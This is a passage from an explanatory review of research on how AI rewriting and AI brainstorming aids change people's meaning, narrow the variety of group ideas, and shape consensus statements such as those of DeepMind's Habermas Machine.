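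Details like these are often unique to one contributor. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human contributions to published debates with essays by language models. The models wrote from the debate question or a sketch of a writer's position, so the similarity of their essays is not evidence about rewording. But across 195 New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments had no close match from another writer in the same debate, and people tended to give more concrete reasons than the models. Newspapers invite people who are likely to disagree, so a staff meeting would probably contain more repetition. Even so, an editor that generalizes specific points could remove many arguments that nobody else will make.

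### Does the meaning survive?

One safeguard is to have a second model compare each edited idea with the original. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested four models as judges. He changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "some streams" to "all streams". The judges should have rejected the altered passage both when the rest of it was left as written and when one of the four models, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded everything around the altered sentence.

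| Judge model | Wrongly approved, only the claim changed | Wrongly approved, surrounding text also reworded | Wrongly approved, reworded text with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The models missed more changes when the whole passage was reworded, as it would be by an idea editor. DeepSeek's model approved one rewrite that changed "often" to "always", calling the change minor. A checklist covering qualifications, frequency and certainty removed most of these errors. Kaliutau didn't include fully reworded passages that kept their meaning, so the checklist might also lead the models to reject good edits. Language models wrote the passages, and the claims were altered on purpose, so the figures don't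 show how often an ordinary edit goes wrong.

People also find these comparisons difficult. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers compared original and reworded claims, with the changed words highlighted. Some rewrites added only one word. The researchers said the meaning was the same in 81.8% of 391 judgments. When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed 79% of the time, which isn't much better than chance when most answers are "same meaning".

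In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied how models change human writing when nobody plants an error. They asked nine models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving their voice and meaning. They scored each post's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of posts whose stance was already known. Their main analysis kept only rewrites on the same side as the original, so it measured changes in the strength of a stance rather than reversals. The models often moved posts in a consistent direction, such as towards gun control and against atheism, and the patterns were largely similar across models from different companies.

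An embedding score might partly reflect the polished style of a rewrite instead of its stance. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested their method by adding ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the scores moved in the expected directions. For instance, a more conservative instruction weakened or reversed the shift in favour of abortion. Style is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

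A small shift can grow when people respond to one another's edited words. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by having each person repeatedly average their starting opinion with the edited opinions of the people around them. Suppose everyone starts at the same opinion, x₀, and gives it weight λ. An edit keeps a share m of the writer's opinion and takes the rest from a fixed point, ν, towards which the model pulls every text. If x is the opinion at which people stop changing, then:

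x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)[mx + (1 − m)ν]

Solving for x gives:

x = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

If everyone starts at 0.5 and the editor moves each text a tenth of the way towards 0.8, the first edit changes 0.5 to only 0.53. But if people give their starting opinion a weight of 0.2, the group settles at about 0.586, a shift nearly three times as large as the first edit's. This assumes that nobody notices the edits or explains what they meant, though people could do both in a small group that also talks.

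A model asked only to fix grammar can still change an argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after feedback from an expert, and the researchers gave three models the same first drafts and feedback. One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". A model asked for a grammar edit reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.

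The students' own revisions shifted the embeddings short distances in varied directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction. Since embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, this alone doesn't show that the arguments had changed. The loss of voice is more concrete in the word counts. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%.

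*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models rewrote personal stories, they used fewer words that link causes to effects and more abstract language. When asked to preserve the author's voice, the models made smaller changes, but mostly in the same direction. In a group discussion, this kind of rewriting could preserve a person's proposal but make the reason for it less explicit.

AI editing doesn't always change style much. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that it slightly increased the variety of vocabulary in human documents and slightly reduced their entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Text written entirely by AI scored high on both measures, so editing didn't make human text resemble it. This is compatible with Abdulhai's results, because a document can keep a varied vocabulary after losing most of its pronouns. But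 it is evidence against assuming that every edited text sounds like a chatbot. Light editing has a disadvantage for a system like AI-deation, because colleagues may recognise someone more easily when more of their style is preserved.

Most of these studies used paragraphs or essays, while a brainstorming idea may be a single line. An idea like "Run a night bus" has no hedges or anecdotes to lose. But a short idea can be harder to edit faithfully, because it gives the model little context for interpreting an unclear phrase.

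### Asking the author

In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, participants wrote their own paragraphs, then edited the AI's versions until they felt that these reflected their opinions. The researchers then checked how other people understood the approved text. Participants changed the AI's text in only 23% of cases, usually slightly. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

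Readers nevertheless rated AI-assisted writers as 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and somewhat less angry, even after versions that writers had liked less than their own were excluded. The differences were largest when the AI had worked from only a rating or bullet points. When it had the writer's full paragraph, which is the closest case to an idea editor, ratings still changed by an average of 4.8 points when the AI was told to "rewrite" the paragraph and 6 points when told to "improve" it.

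These results don't prove that the writers approved something false. Someone who struggles to write may hold a stronger opinion than her own paragraph conveys, and the AI version may have corrected that. The writers' preference for the AI version gives this explanation some support. But when Röttger and colleagues asked writers how acceptable various effects of AI would be, they rated seeming "more extreme" at only 35 out of 100 on average, compared with about 81 for seeming clearer. Many may therefore have approved a paragraph for its clarity and paid less attention to how strongly it stated their position.

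In a second experiment, some writers had to acknowledge a warning, such as a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings didn't lead them to edit the AI text more often or like it less. These warnings described general tendencies, and writers might respond differently if the software showed them that "maybe" had disappeared from their own sentence.

Changing the model worked better than warning the writer, but writers liked the resulting text less. An instruction to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the extra extremity. Röttger and colleagues then had the model produce several versions and used a scoring system to choose the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the extra extremity by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because the chosen versions also made them sound less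 clear and confident. A company that judged its idea editor by how often writers accepted the result would therefore have a reason to keep the version that distorts more.

People may also approve a rewording that no longer sounds like them. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who chose to rely heavily on a model for an essay said the result was less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without one. The model generated much of that text instead of editing a finished idea, but the result still shows why researchers should ask about voice and satisfaction separately.

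On an anonymous board, the timing of the question also matters. If the storekeeper sees the edited suggestion before it is posted, she can privately restore "maybe" or decide that including the 40 minutes is worth the risk of being recognized. Once her colleagues have read it, she can't say "that isn't what I meant" without revealing that the idea was hers.

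## Brainstorming with a chatbot

The storekeeper could check the edited suggestion against what she had written, but if she had asked a chatbot for ideas before writing anything, she would have had no original to compare. She might never have thought of giving porters a key, and nobody, including her, would know the idea was missing. Researchers can detect this kind of loss only by comparing all the ideas from a group of people who used a chatbot with all the ideas from a similar group who didn't.

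Each person's idea can improve while the group's ideas become less varied, because the quality of an idea doesn't depend on how much it differs from the others. Suppose ten residents each suggest one improvement to their library. Working alone, they suggest ten different ideas, which judges rate 5 out of 10 on average. With a chatbot's help, seven of them suggest a repair café, and judges who each read only one suggestion rate it 7. All seven residents may have done better than they would have alone, but the library now has four ideas to choose from instead of ten.

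### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked without AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Of those who could ask, 88% did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had used AI.

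Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories by unaided writers. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and whether it could grow into a publishable book. When writers could request only one idea, the gains were 5.4% for novelty and 3.7% for usefulness. Writers who had done badly on a short creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

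Doshi and Hauser then measured how similar each story's embedding was to the average embedding of the other stories from the same condition. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so both increases were about a tenth of that range.

The writers had partly anchored on the AI ideas they read. Their stories were about 5% closer to the AI idea they had received than unaided stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic. GPT-4 generated separate ideas for each writer, and anchoring on ideas as varied as the writers' own would not have made the stories more alike. Presumably GPT-4's ideas resembled one another.

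Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. The writers couldn't notice the narrowing because they didn't see each other's stories. The experiment also differed from a group discussion because the writers worked alone and could request ideas from the model but not discuss them with it.

### How large is the effect?

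Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, both found that AI makes ideas more alike, but they differ on the size of the effect. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that AI reduced the diversity of ideas, with an effect of g = −0.86, usually considered large. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) covered 19 studies with 61 separate results and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives it as d = 0.334. The signs are opposite because the first meta-analysis measured diversity and the second measured similarity.

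Both d and g express the gap between two groups in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare results from different scales. Hedges' g also includes a correction, J, for small samples:

g = J × (mean with AI − mean without AI) / pooled standard deviation

J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9), where N is the number of people in both groups

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) had some people develop an idea alone and had a model rewrite other people's ideas. Idea diversity averaged 0.343 for the 99 people without AI and 0.309 for the 101 whose ideas the model rewrote. The standard deviations were 0.108 and 0.059, which pool to about 0.087. Diversity was therefore 0.034, or 0.39 standard deviations, lower with AI. The small-sample correction (J = 0.996) barely changes this result.

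If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a g of −0.86 would mean a random AI-assisted idea was less distinctive than a random unassisted one about 73% of the time. An effect of 0.334 would correspond to about 59%, and no difference to 50%.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the larger estimate is based on so few studies. Most of the 28 studies compared the creativity of people and AI, and only four measured AI's effect on diversity. Those four provided six results from 1,017 people. The larger estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.33 to −0.40, and the smaller estimate lies just outside it. When Holzner and colleagues removed one outlier, the larger estimate shrank to −0.66.

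The six results are also not fully independent, because two of them come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Those two are presumably one for each AI condition, and both conditions share a control group. Another of the four studies seems to have compared people's stories with stories by 60 models. If so, it didn't test people working with AI.

Holzner and colleagues ended their search in May 2025. De Rooij and Biskjaer included studies published up to early 2026, according to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026). They also covered visual art and very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. The narrowing was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. Three of Holzner's six results came from that kind of task, and three from story writing.

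The unit of analysis differs too. Holzner and colleagues treated each result as a separate experiment, whereas de Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model. That model accounts for the similarity among results from the same study, so a study that reports ten results doesn't count as ten studies.

The choice of measure affects g because g divides the difference between groups by the spread of the scores. An idea's average distance from a hundred others varies less from idea to idea than a single distance does, so the same narrowing produces a larger g. Most of the studies de Rooij and Biskjaer included used embeddings, but some used experts' ratings of variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared AI's own ideas with people's in five data sets and found effects ranging from 0.38 to 5.54.

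The smaller figure is the better estimate of the average because it comes from more studies and a more suitable model. But the effect is likely to be larger than average for defined problems, such as when a council asks residents how to improve a bus service. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that after people use AI, their ideas stay more alike in later tasks done without it, though only a few studies tested this.

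The benefit to individuals is no more certain than the loss of variety. Holzner and colleagues estimate that working with AI increases creativity by g = 0.27, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.53, but removing any one of certain studies makes the result statistically insignificant. The gain was 0.65 for laypeople, with no detectable gain for academics and business people.

### Brainstorming together

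Most of this research studies people who work alone, like the nominal groups of older brainstorming experiments. The AI-peer experiment by La Scala and colleagues is one of the few in which people shared a board with each other and a model. Its 23 groups of students had 15 minutes to come up with ideas for a project they had already chosen. The AI's ideas averaged 0.64 for originality on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the students' ideas.

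The AI peer's two harmful effects appeared in different conditions. The number of ideas fell only in live sharing (d = −0.61, 94% interval −1.22 to −0.07). Originality fell slightly, and only in rounds (d = −0.24), with an interval that barely includes zero (−0.51 to 0.01).

La Scala and colleagues suggest that AI ideas appearing on a live board interrupt people's thinking, much as production blocking does in a spoken brainstorm. Rounds leave time to think between interruptions, but students may have made less effort once they saw how good the AI's ideas were. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Students also talked to one another away from the board, and at least one group had brainstormed beforehand.

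The large drop in the number of ideas may not be due to the AI. Students sharing ideas live without AI produced far more than students in any of the other three conditions, so their classroom may have been unusually productive. The experiment also didn't measure how much the ideas on each board differed from one another. A board could become more varied even if the students' own ideas became less original, because it also contained the AI's ideas. Students rated the experience more highly with the AI peer, so their ratings would not have revealed a problem.

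In *Q&A*, an interview published by Penn State, McAuliffe (2026) reports that Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and colleagues asked whether a chatbot is as good a partner as another person. They compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with AI. Partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects and writing stories. People working with AI listed about 12 uses per object and human pairs listed 10, but the human pairs' ideas were more varied, and this gap in variety grew as they went on.

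The AI's ideas seemed more original at first, but they were about 13 words long, compared with three for people's. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Automatic scoring can make a long-winded idea seem more original than a short one with the same content.

The 68 human pairs drew on the experiences of 136 people, compared with only 72 people in the AI group, so their pooled ideas would be expected to vary somewhat more. But when Lai and Beaty looked at one person's contributions without the partner's, people still had more varied ideas when they worked with another person. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when their partner was a chatbot. If so, the chatbot reduced variety both through its own contributions and by making people try less hard.

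### Who leads, and at what stage

Maier and colleagues tested whether the way people use a model changes the result. They asked 486 British adults to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Everyone with AI used GPT-4.1, but in different ways. Some wrote an idea of up to ten words, which the model rewrote and they could then edit. Others received suggestions, or analogies and questions that prompted them to develop the idea themselves. Another group used a chatbot without special instructions. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas.

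| How people used the model | Idea quality | Idea diversity | Sense of ownership (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| Model rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |
| Model made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Model asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |

Ideas were best but least varied when the chatbot rewrote them. When it asked questions instead, the ideas were somewhat weaker but stayed varied, and people felt more strongly that the ideas were their own. In a sample of 20 conversations from each AI condition, 90% of the people whose ideas the chatbot rewrote accepted its version without developing it further. People found the questions more demanding, rating the mental effort at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for rewriting.

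The ten-word limit applied only to people whose ideas the model rewrote, so the model had to invent most of the detail. In a second experiment with 640 people, Maier and colleagues gave everyone the same 15-word limit and asked for products that students might buy. Questions again led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite (d = 0.39), but this time suggestions led to even more varied ideas. When the model rewrote ideas in stages and let people choose between versions, the diversity of the pool was not significantly different from when it asked questions. Putting the person in charge therefore doesn't fully explain the results, and having several chances to choose or redirect may matter as much.

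In the first experiment, people who used an ordinary chatbot produced ideas no less varied than those of people without AI, which is evidence against the view that AI always narrows a pool of ideas. Maier and colleagues think the lack of narrowing may be partly because some ideas ignored the limits of the task. An embedding measure counts irrelevant ideas as variety, so a high diversity score is good only if the ideas are also usable.

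In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the stage at which a person contributes. They split story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or AI agent did each step and passed on the result. All-AI chains wrote more creative but less varied stories than all-human chains. The researchers then put people into a single role in otherwise all-AI chains.

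Having people write the plan made the stories more varied without making them less creative, and the added variety lasted through all the later AI steps. Having people make the revisions also made the stories more varied, but less creative. Having them write or review the draft helped much less. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what they received, while people more often removed or transformed it, which may be why an unusual plan survived. There were only 20 to 30 chains in each condition, and a story plan isn't the same as a group's first list of ideas.

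*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Results were more varied when an agent supplied the ideas and people wrote the final text than when people supplied the ideas and the agent wrote them up. The two findings are compatible, though, because AI revised people's drafts twice in Li's experiment, whereas nobody revised the people's text in this one. Together they suggest that people should set the direction or have the final say, and that contributions made in between are the easiest to lose.

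The same study found that diversity sometimes peaked when only some people used AI. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a share p of people in a large group replace their own idea with the model's. Let H be the average distance between two human ideas, A the distance between two AI ideas, and M the distance between one of each. Then:

average distance = (1 − p)²H + 2p(1 − p)M + p²A

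If H is 0.7, A is 0.6 and M is 0.8, a pool without AI scores 0.7 and a pool of only AI ideas scores 0.6. When a third of the people use AI, the pool scores about 0.73, more than either. The model then adds ideas that people wouldn't have had, without crowding out theirs. This works only when M is larger than H, meaning that the model's ideas differ more from people's ideas than people's ideas differ from each other.

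### Asking for more varied ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether giving the model better instructions avoids the problem, using ideas for products that cost up to $50 and would appeal to college students. The human ideas came from a course that 50 MBA students took in 2021, before chatbots were common. The scores below are average distances between ideas, so a higher score means the ideas were more varied.

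| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Mixture from four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o reasoning in steps | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with an ordinary request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
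| GPT-4o giving one idea in each new chat | 0.452 |

Asking a language model to make ideas bolder backfired. After it revised each of 100 ideas twice to be bolder, many had gained similar features, especially scents. A scented product might look daring on its own, but not on a page full of them. Personas and constraints probably worked better because they gave the model a different starting point each time, such as a nursing student who works nights or a rule that the product must fit in an envelope.

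The lowest score is the most worrying for groups. GPT-4o's ideas were much more alike when it gave a single idea in each new chat than when it listed many in one conversation, where it could avoid repeating itself. Fifty people who each ask a chatbot for one idea are in much the same position as those separate chats, though their different wording and follow-up questions should make the ideas more varied.

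Writing style accounts for little of the difference in diversity between the students' ideas and GPT-4's. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a model reword both sets, 80–90% of the difference remained. The rewording also didn't change people's interest in buying the students' products, which counts against the fear that tidier wording alone makes people prefer an idea.

Personas don't reliably make ideas more varied. In another data set that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, on business ideas for reducing waste, random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons. For the student products, stranger personas moved the ideas away from the students' but left them in clusters.

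Mixing models may also work less well than the table suggests. Dolan describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's, even though they came from different models.

The newest model that Terwiesch and colleagues tested dates from February 2025, and La Scala's and Maier's experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are out of date. Most of the later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tried produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but one from January 2025 scored only 0.495 because it kept suggesting desk organisers. A newer model may therefore still have the problem, and it would need to be tested on the task at hand to find out.

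Another approach is to change what people gain from being different. In Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma, a writer has no reason to turn down a good AI idea just because strangers may have received similar ones. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) varied people's incentives as they wrote stories with AI. Participants who anchored heavily on AI drafts wrote less varied stories. But people chose how much to rely on the drafts, and those who relied on them most may have had less distinctive ideas anyway. Still, a group that rewards only the best-written suggestion gives its members a reason to accept the chatbot's.

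### If the best idea is still in the pool

A company that plans to launch one product may not care whether the other 99 ideas resemble each other. Terwiesch and colleagues provide strong evidence for this objection. They asked people whether they would buy products based on 200 student ideas and 200 GPT-4 ideas. The average purchase probability was about 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's ideas without examples, and 49% for its ideas when the researchers gave it six successful ones from earlier courses. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. The examples gave it some unfair help, but it produced 15 of the 35 without them.

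The theorem on group error doesn't help here, since what matters is the best of n attempts. If quality follows a bell curve and the attempts are independent, then:

expected quality of the best idea = average quality + c × standard deviation

The value of c grows with the number of ideas, from about 1.54 for 10 to 2.51 for 100. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the best of 100 student ideas would score about 65.5, and the best of 100 independent GPT-4 ideas would score 71.5. But near-duplicates aren't independent, and if the 100 AI ideas amounted to only 10 different ones, the best would score 61.8, below the students' best. GPT-4 would need about 22 different ideas to match the students. A narrower pool can therefore still produce a better top idea if its average is high enough and it isn't too repetitive.

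Generating more ideas is also cheap, and it brings the AI's ideas closer to the students'. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. The student idea farthest from any AI idea was still 0.711 away. Student ideas far from any AI idea attracted less interest from buyers on average, so the ideas the model missed were mostly poor ones.

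The objection is convincing when a group wants one winning idea and can recognise it. Purchase surveys work well for a $50 product but may undervalue something unfamiliar. A group that can't test its ideas may need several different ones in case its favourite fails. The advantage also shrinks if competitors ask the same model and get the same idea.

It is weaker still when the group needs to learn something from its members. The hospital could not have learned from AI-generated ideas, however many it had, that its night porters sometimes wait 40 minutes at the storeroom door. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o problems that students had identified and asked it for new solutions, its ideas were more varied than those it gave in response to an ordinary request. The students didn't take part in that step, but a hospital could try dividing the work the same way by asking staff what goes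 wrong before anyone uses a chatbot.

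## The Habermas Machine and its group statements

A hospital that asks its staff what goes wrong before anyone opens a chatbot should get a varied list of problems. But the staff may later need a single text that most of them can accept, such as a proposal to management. Such a text is meant to win agreement, and it risks doing so by leaving out someone's stance or reason. The best-known attempt to have AI write such texts is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built for small groups of people who disagree about politics. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher whose work on public reasoning shaped the theory of deliberative democracy.

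*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, using data collected in 2023. Both of the machine's language models were versions of Chinchilla, which dates from 2022. Today's models are far more capable, so the results about drafting are now historical. The experiments are still worth studying because they tracked what happened to minority opinions at each stage.

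### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five people consider whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion, usually with reasons. They don't talk to each other or read what the others wrote. Mediators call this a caucus procedure because the mediator deals with each person separately before proposing something to everyone.

A first language model reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. The researchers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly. A second, much smaller model then predicts how each member would rank the candidates. It reads the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and gives the candidate a score, r. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

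probability that a member prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is about 73%.

The system combines the five predicted rankings in a simulated election using the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose three candidates are near copies of one another and each is one member's favourite, while the other two members favour a fourth candidate. If only first choices counted, the fourth would win, although three of the five members prefer any of the copies to it. In the two-way comparisons, each copy beats the fourth by three votes to two. If the comparisons form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method selects the candidate with the strongest chains of wins.

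*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers members' preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. The members do vote later, after the system has repeated the procedure to produce several statements. They rate and rank these statements, and each member then writes a private critique of the winner. The first model uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write new candidates, which go through the simulated election and the real vote again. Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

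Giving every vote equal weight doesn't protect a minority. If three members slightly prefer a one-sided statement and two strongly object to it, the three win. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues describe a 2022 predecessor in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. It could account for strength of feeling because it added up how much each member would agree with a statement, but that rule rewards people who exaggerate.

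In the predecessor, Bakker and colleagues also directly tested whether members notice when a statement ignores their opinions. They secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, and those members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement. The statements therefore did depend on what individuals had written. However, a missing stance is an obvious reason to object, and members might not notice if a statement included their stance but left out their reason for it.

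### The machine against human writers

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for every statement their group preferred, but they weren't professionals. In each round, the other members saw one statement by the machine and one by the mediator, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

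Some of this advantage may come from length, since the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105. Length affected both the rankings and the ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length, but the 56–44 split might not hold between texts of equal length. The comparison also had no critique stage, so it tested only first drafts. A professional mediator, or an amateur who could revise, might have done better. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

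Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical than those written by amateurs, better at capturing the majority's perspective, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view or summarised the opinions fairly. The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. That claim fits the finding about the writer's own opinion but is hard to reconcile with the result on fair summaries.

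### How much of the minority's opinion gets in

The researchers also measured inclusion with embeddings. Ordinary embedding comparisons can miss a reversal of meaning, so Tessler and colleagues embedded two extra sentences for each question, one agreeing with the proposal and one disagreeing. The line from the second to the first served as a scale of opinion. If v, a and n are the embeddings of a text, the agreeing sentence and the disagreeing sentence, the text's position can be written as:

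position = (v − n) · (a − n) / |a − n|²

The disagreeing sentence then scores 0 and the agreeing one scores 1. The researchers treated each group statement as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's positions and estimated the weights. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

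The increase moves the statement only slightly. If the majority's opinions average 0.8 and the minority's average 0.2, raising the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 moves the statement from about 0.63 (0.29 × 0.2 + 0.71 × 0.8) to about 0.58. Still, the shift favours the minority, which counts against the suspicion that the machine simply wrote down what most people thought. About 96% of the statements fell within the range of their own group's opinions.

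The score measures which side a text takes and how firmly, but not the reasons it gives. Suppose one of the five people discussing the voting age is a teacher who opposes the change because she thinks parents would tell her pupils how to vote. One statement might support votes at 16 "although some of us have reservations", and another might support it "although one of us fears that parents would decide for their children". The two could have nearly the same position, but the first flattens her contribution by leaving out her reason. A model could even raise the minority's weight by changing "support" to "cautiously support" while deleting what she wrote about parents. Her reason would show up, if anywhere, in the hundreds of other dimensions of the embedding, which the score doesn't use.

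The score is also fairly noisy. The positions of people's written opinions correlated with their own ratings of the issue at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. That is good enough for an average over many groups, but not for judging whether a particular statement represents a particular teacher. An average weight of 0.36 is also compatible with the minority's opinions having no weight in some groups.

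The score also cannot detect additions. An explainer titled *habermas machine* describes a session from the study's supplementary materials in which a group discussed compulsory voting. The winning statement mostly opposed it and proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, an idea none of the members had suggested. This proposal would probably fall between "yes" and "no" on the scale, so it would look like a faithful compromise. It is useful as a mediator's suggestion, and the members were free to reject it. But it is an example of synthesis bias when the statement is treated as a record of what the five people had said, because a reader would think the idea was theirs.

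### Members moved towards the majority

Participants rated their agreement with each proposal before and after the discussions. In 77% of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments, members began on different sides. The majority then grew in 29–32% of those rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20–26%.

That gap understates the pull of the majority, because chance alone would favour the minority. In a group split four to one, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it. If each of the five had a 10% chance of switching sides, the minority would grow in about 31% of rounds and the majority in about 7%. In the real groups, the majority grew more often than the minority.

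In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups, in which everyone was on the same side, rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Answers from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" counted as the same side, and the measure didn't capture whether members shared one another's reasons. Tessler and colleagues also calculated a group agreement index, the difference between the percentages on the two sides, which rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five joins a majority of four, the index rises by 40 points, from 60 to 100. An average rise of eight points would result if this happened in one group in five and the others didn't change.

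A change of mind isn't flattening in itself, since a good argument ought to change minds. It would be worrying if members changed their views because they read a fluent statement of where the group stood. A control rules out one simple explanation, that people came to agree just by learning what the others thought. The researchers had 372 people in 75 groups rate one another's written opinions, with no mediator and no group statement, and agreement in these groups didn't change.

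The control groups also skipped the critique stage, so they differed from the main experiments in two ways. But the groups with human mediators had no critiques either, and in an exploratory analysis their views converged similarly in the rounds where the human's statement won. *habermas machine* also reports that human mediators raised agreement about as much as the AI did. The effect seems to come from reading a text written on behalf of the whole group, whether a person or an AI writes it.

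It is still unclear why such a text changes people's views. It might set out the arguments more persuasively than five separate paragraphs do, anchor members on its wording, or make them feel that the matter is settled. The researchers checked whether members moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way, and found no clear relationship. They conclude that the contents of the statements caused the change, not repeated exposure to the majority's view. They may be right, but a null result on the same one-dimensional score can't show which contents mattered, if any did.

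The survey answers are more encouraging. In 60.3% of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed, and in 66.6% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. These figures must overlap, so in at least a quarter of rounds, participants who hadn't changed their minds still preferred the group's wording to their own. If they were right that it expressed their view better, the statement had corrected their contribution. But participants in Röttger and colleagues' study also often preferred AI versions that made them seem more extreme to readers.

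### A citizens' assembly with one writer

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation, had recruited to match the UK population. The participants met online for three weekly sessions and discussed nine questions. A real citizens' assembly usually hears from experts first, but these participants did not. Agreement within groups rose about as much as in the earlier experiments. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could check whether separate groups changed their views in the same direction.

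| Position | Support before | Support after |
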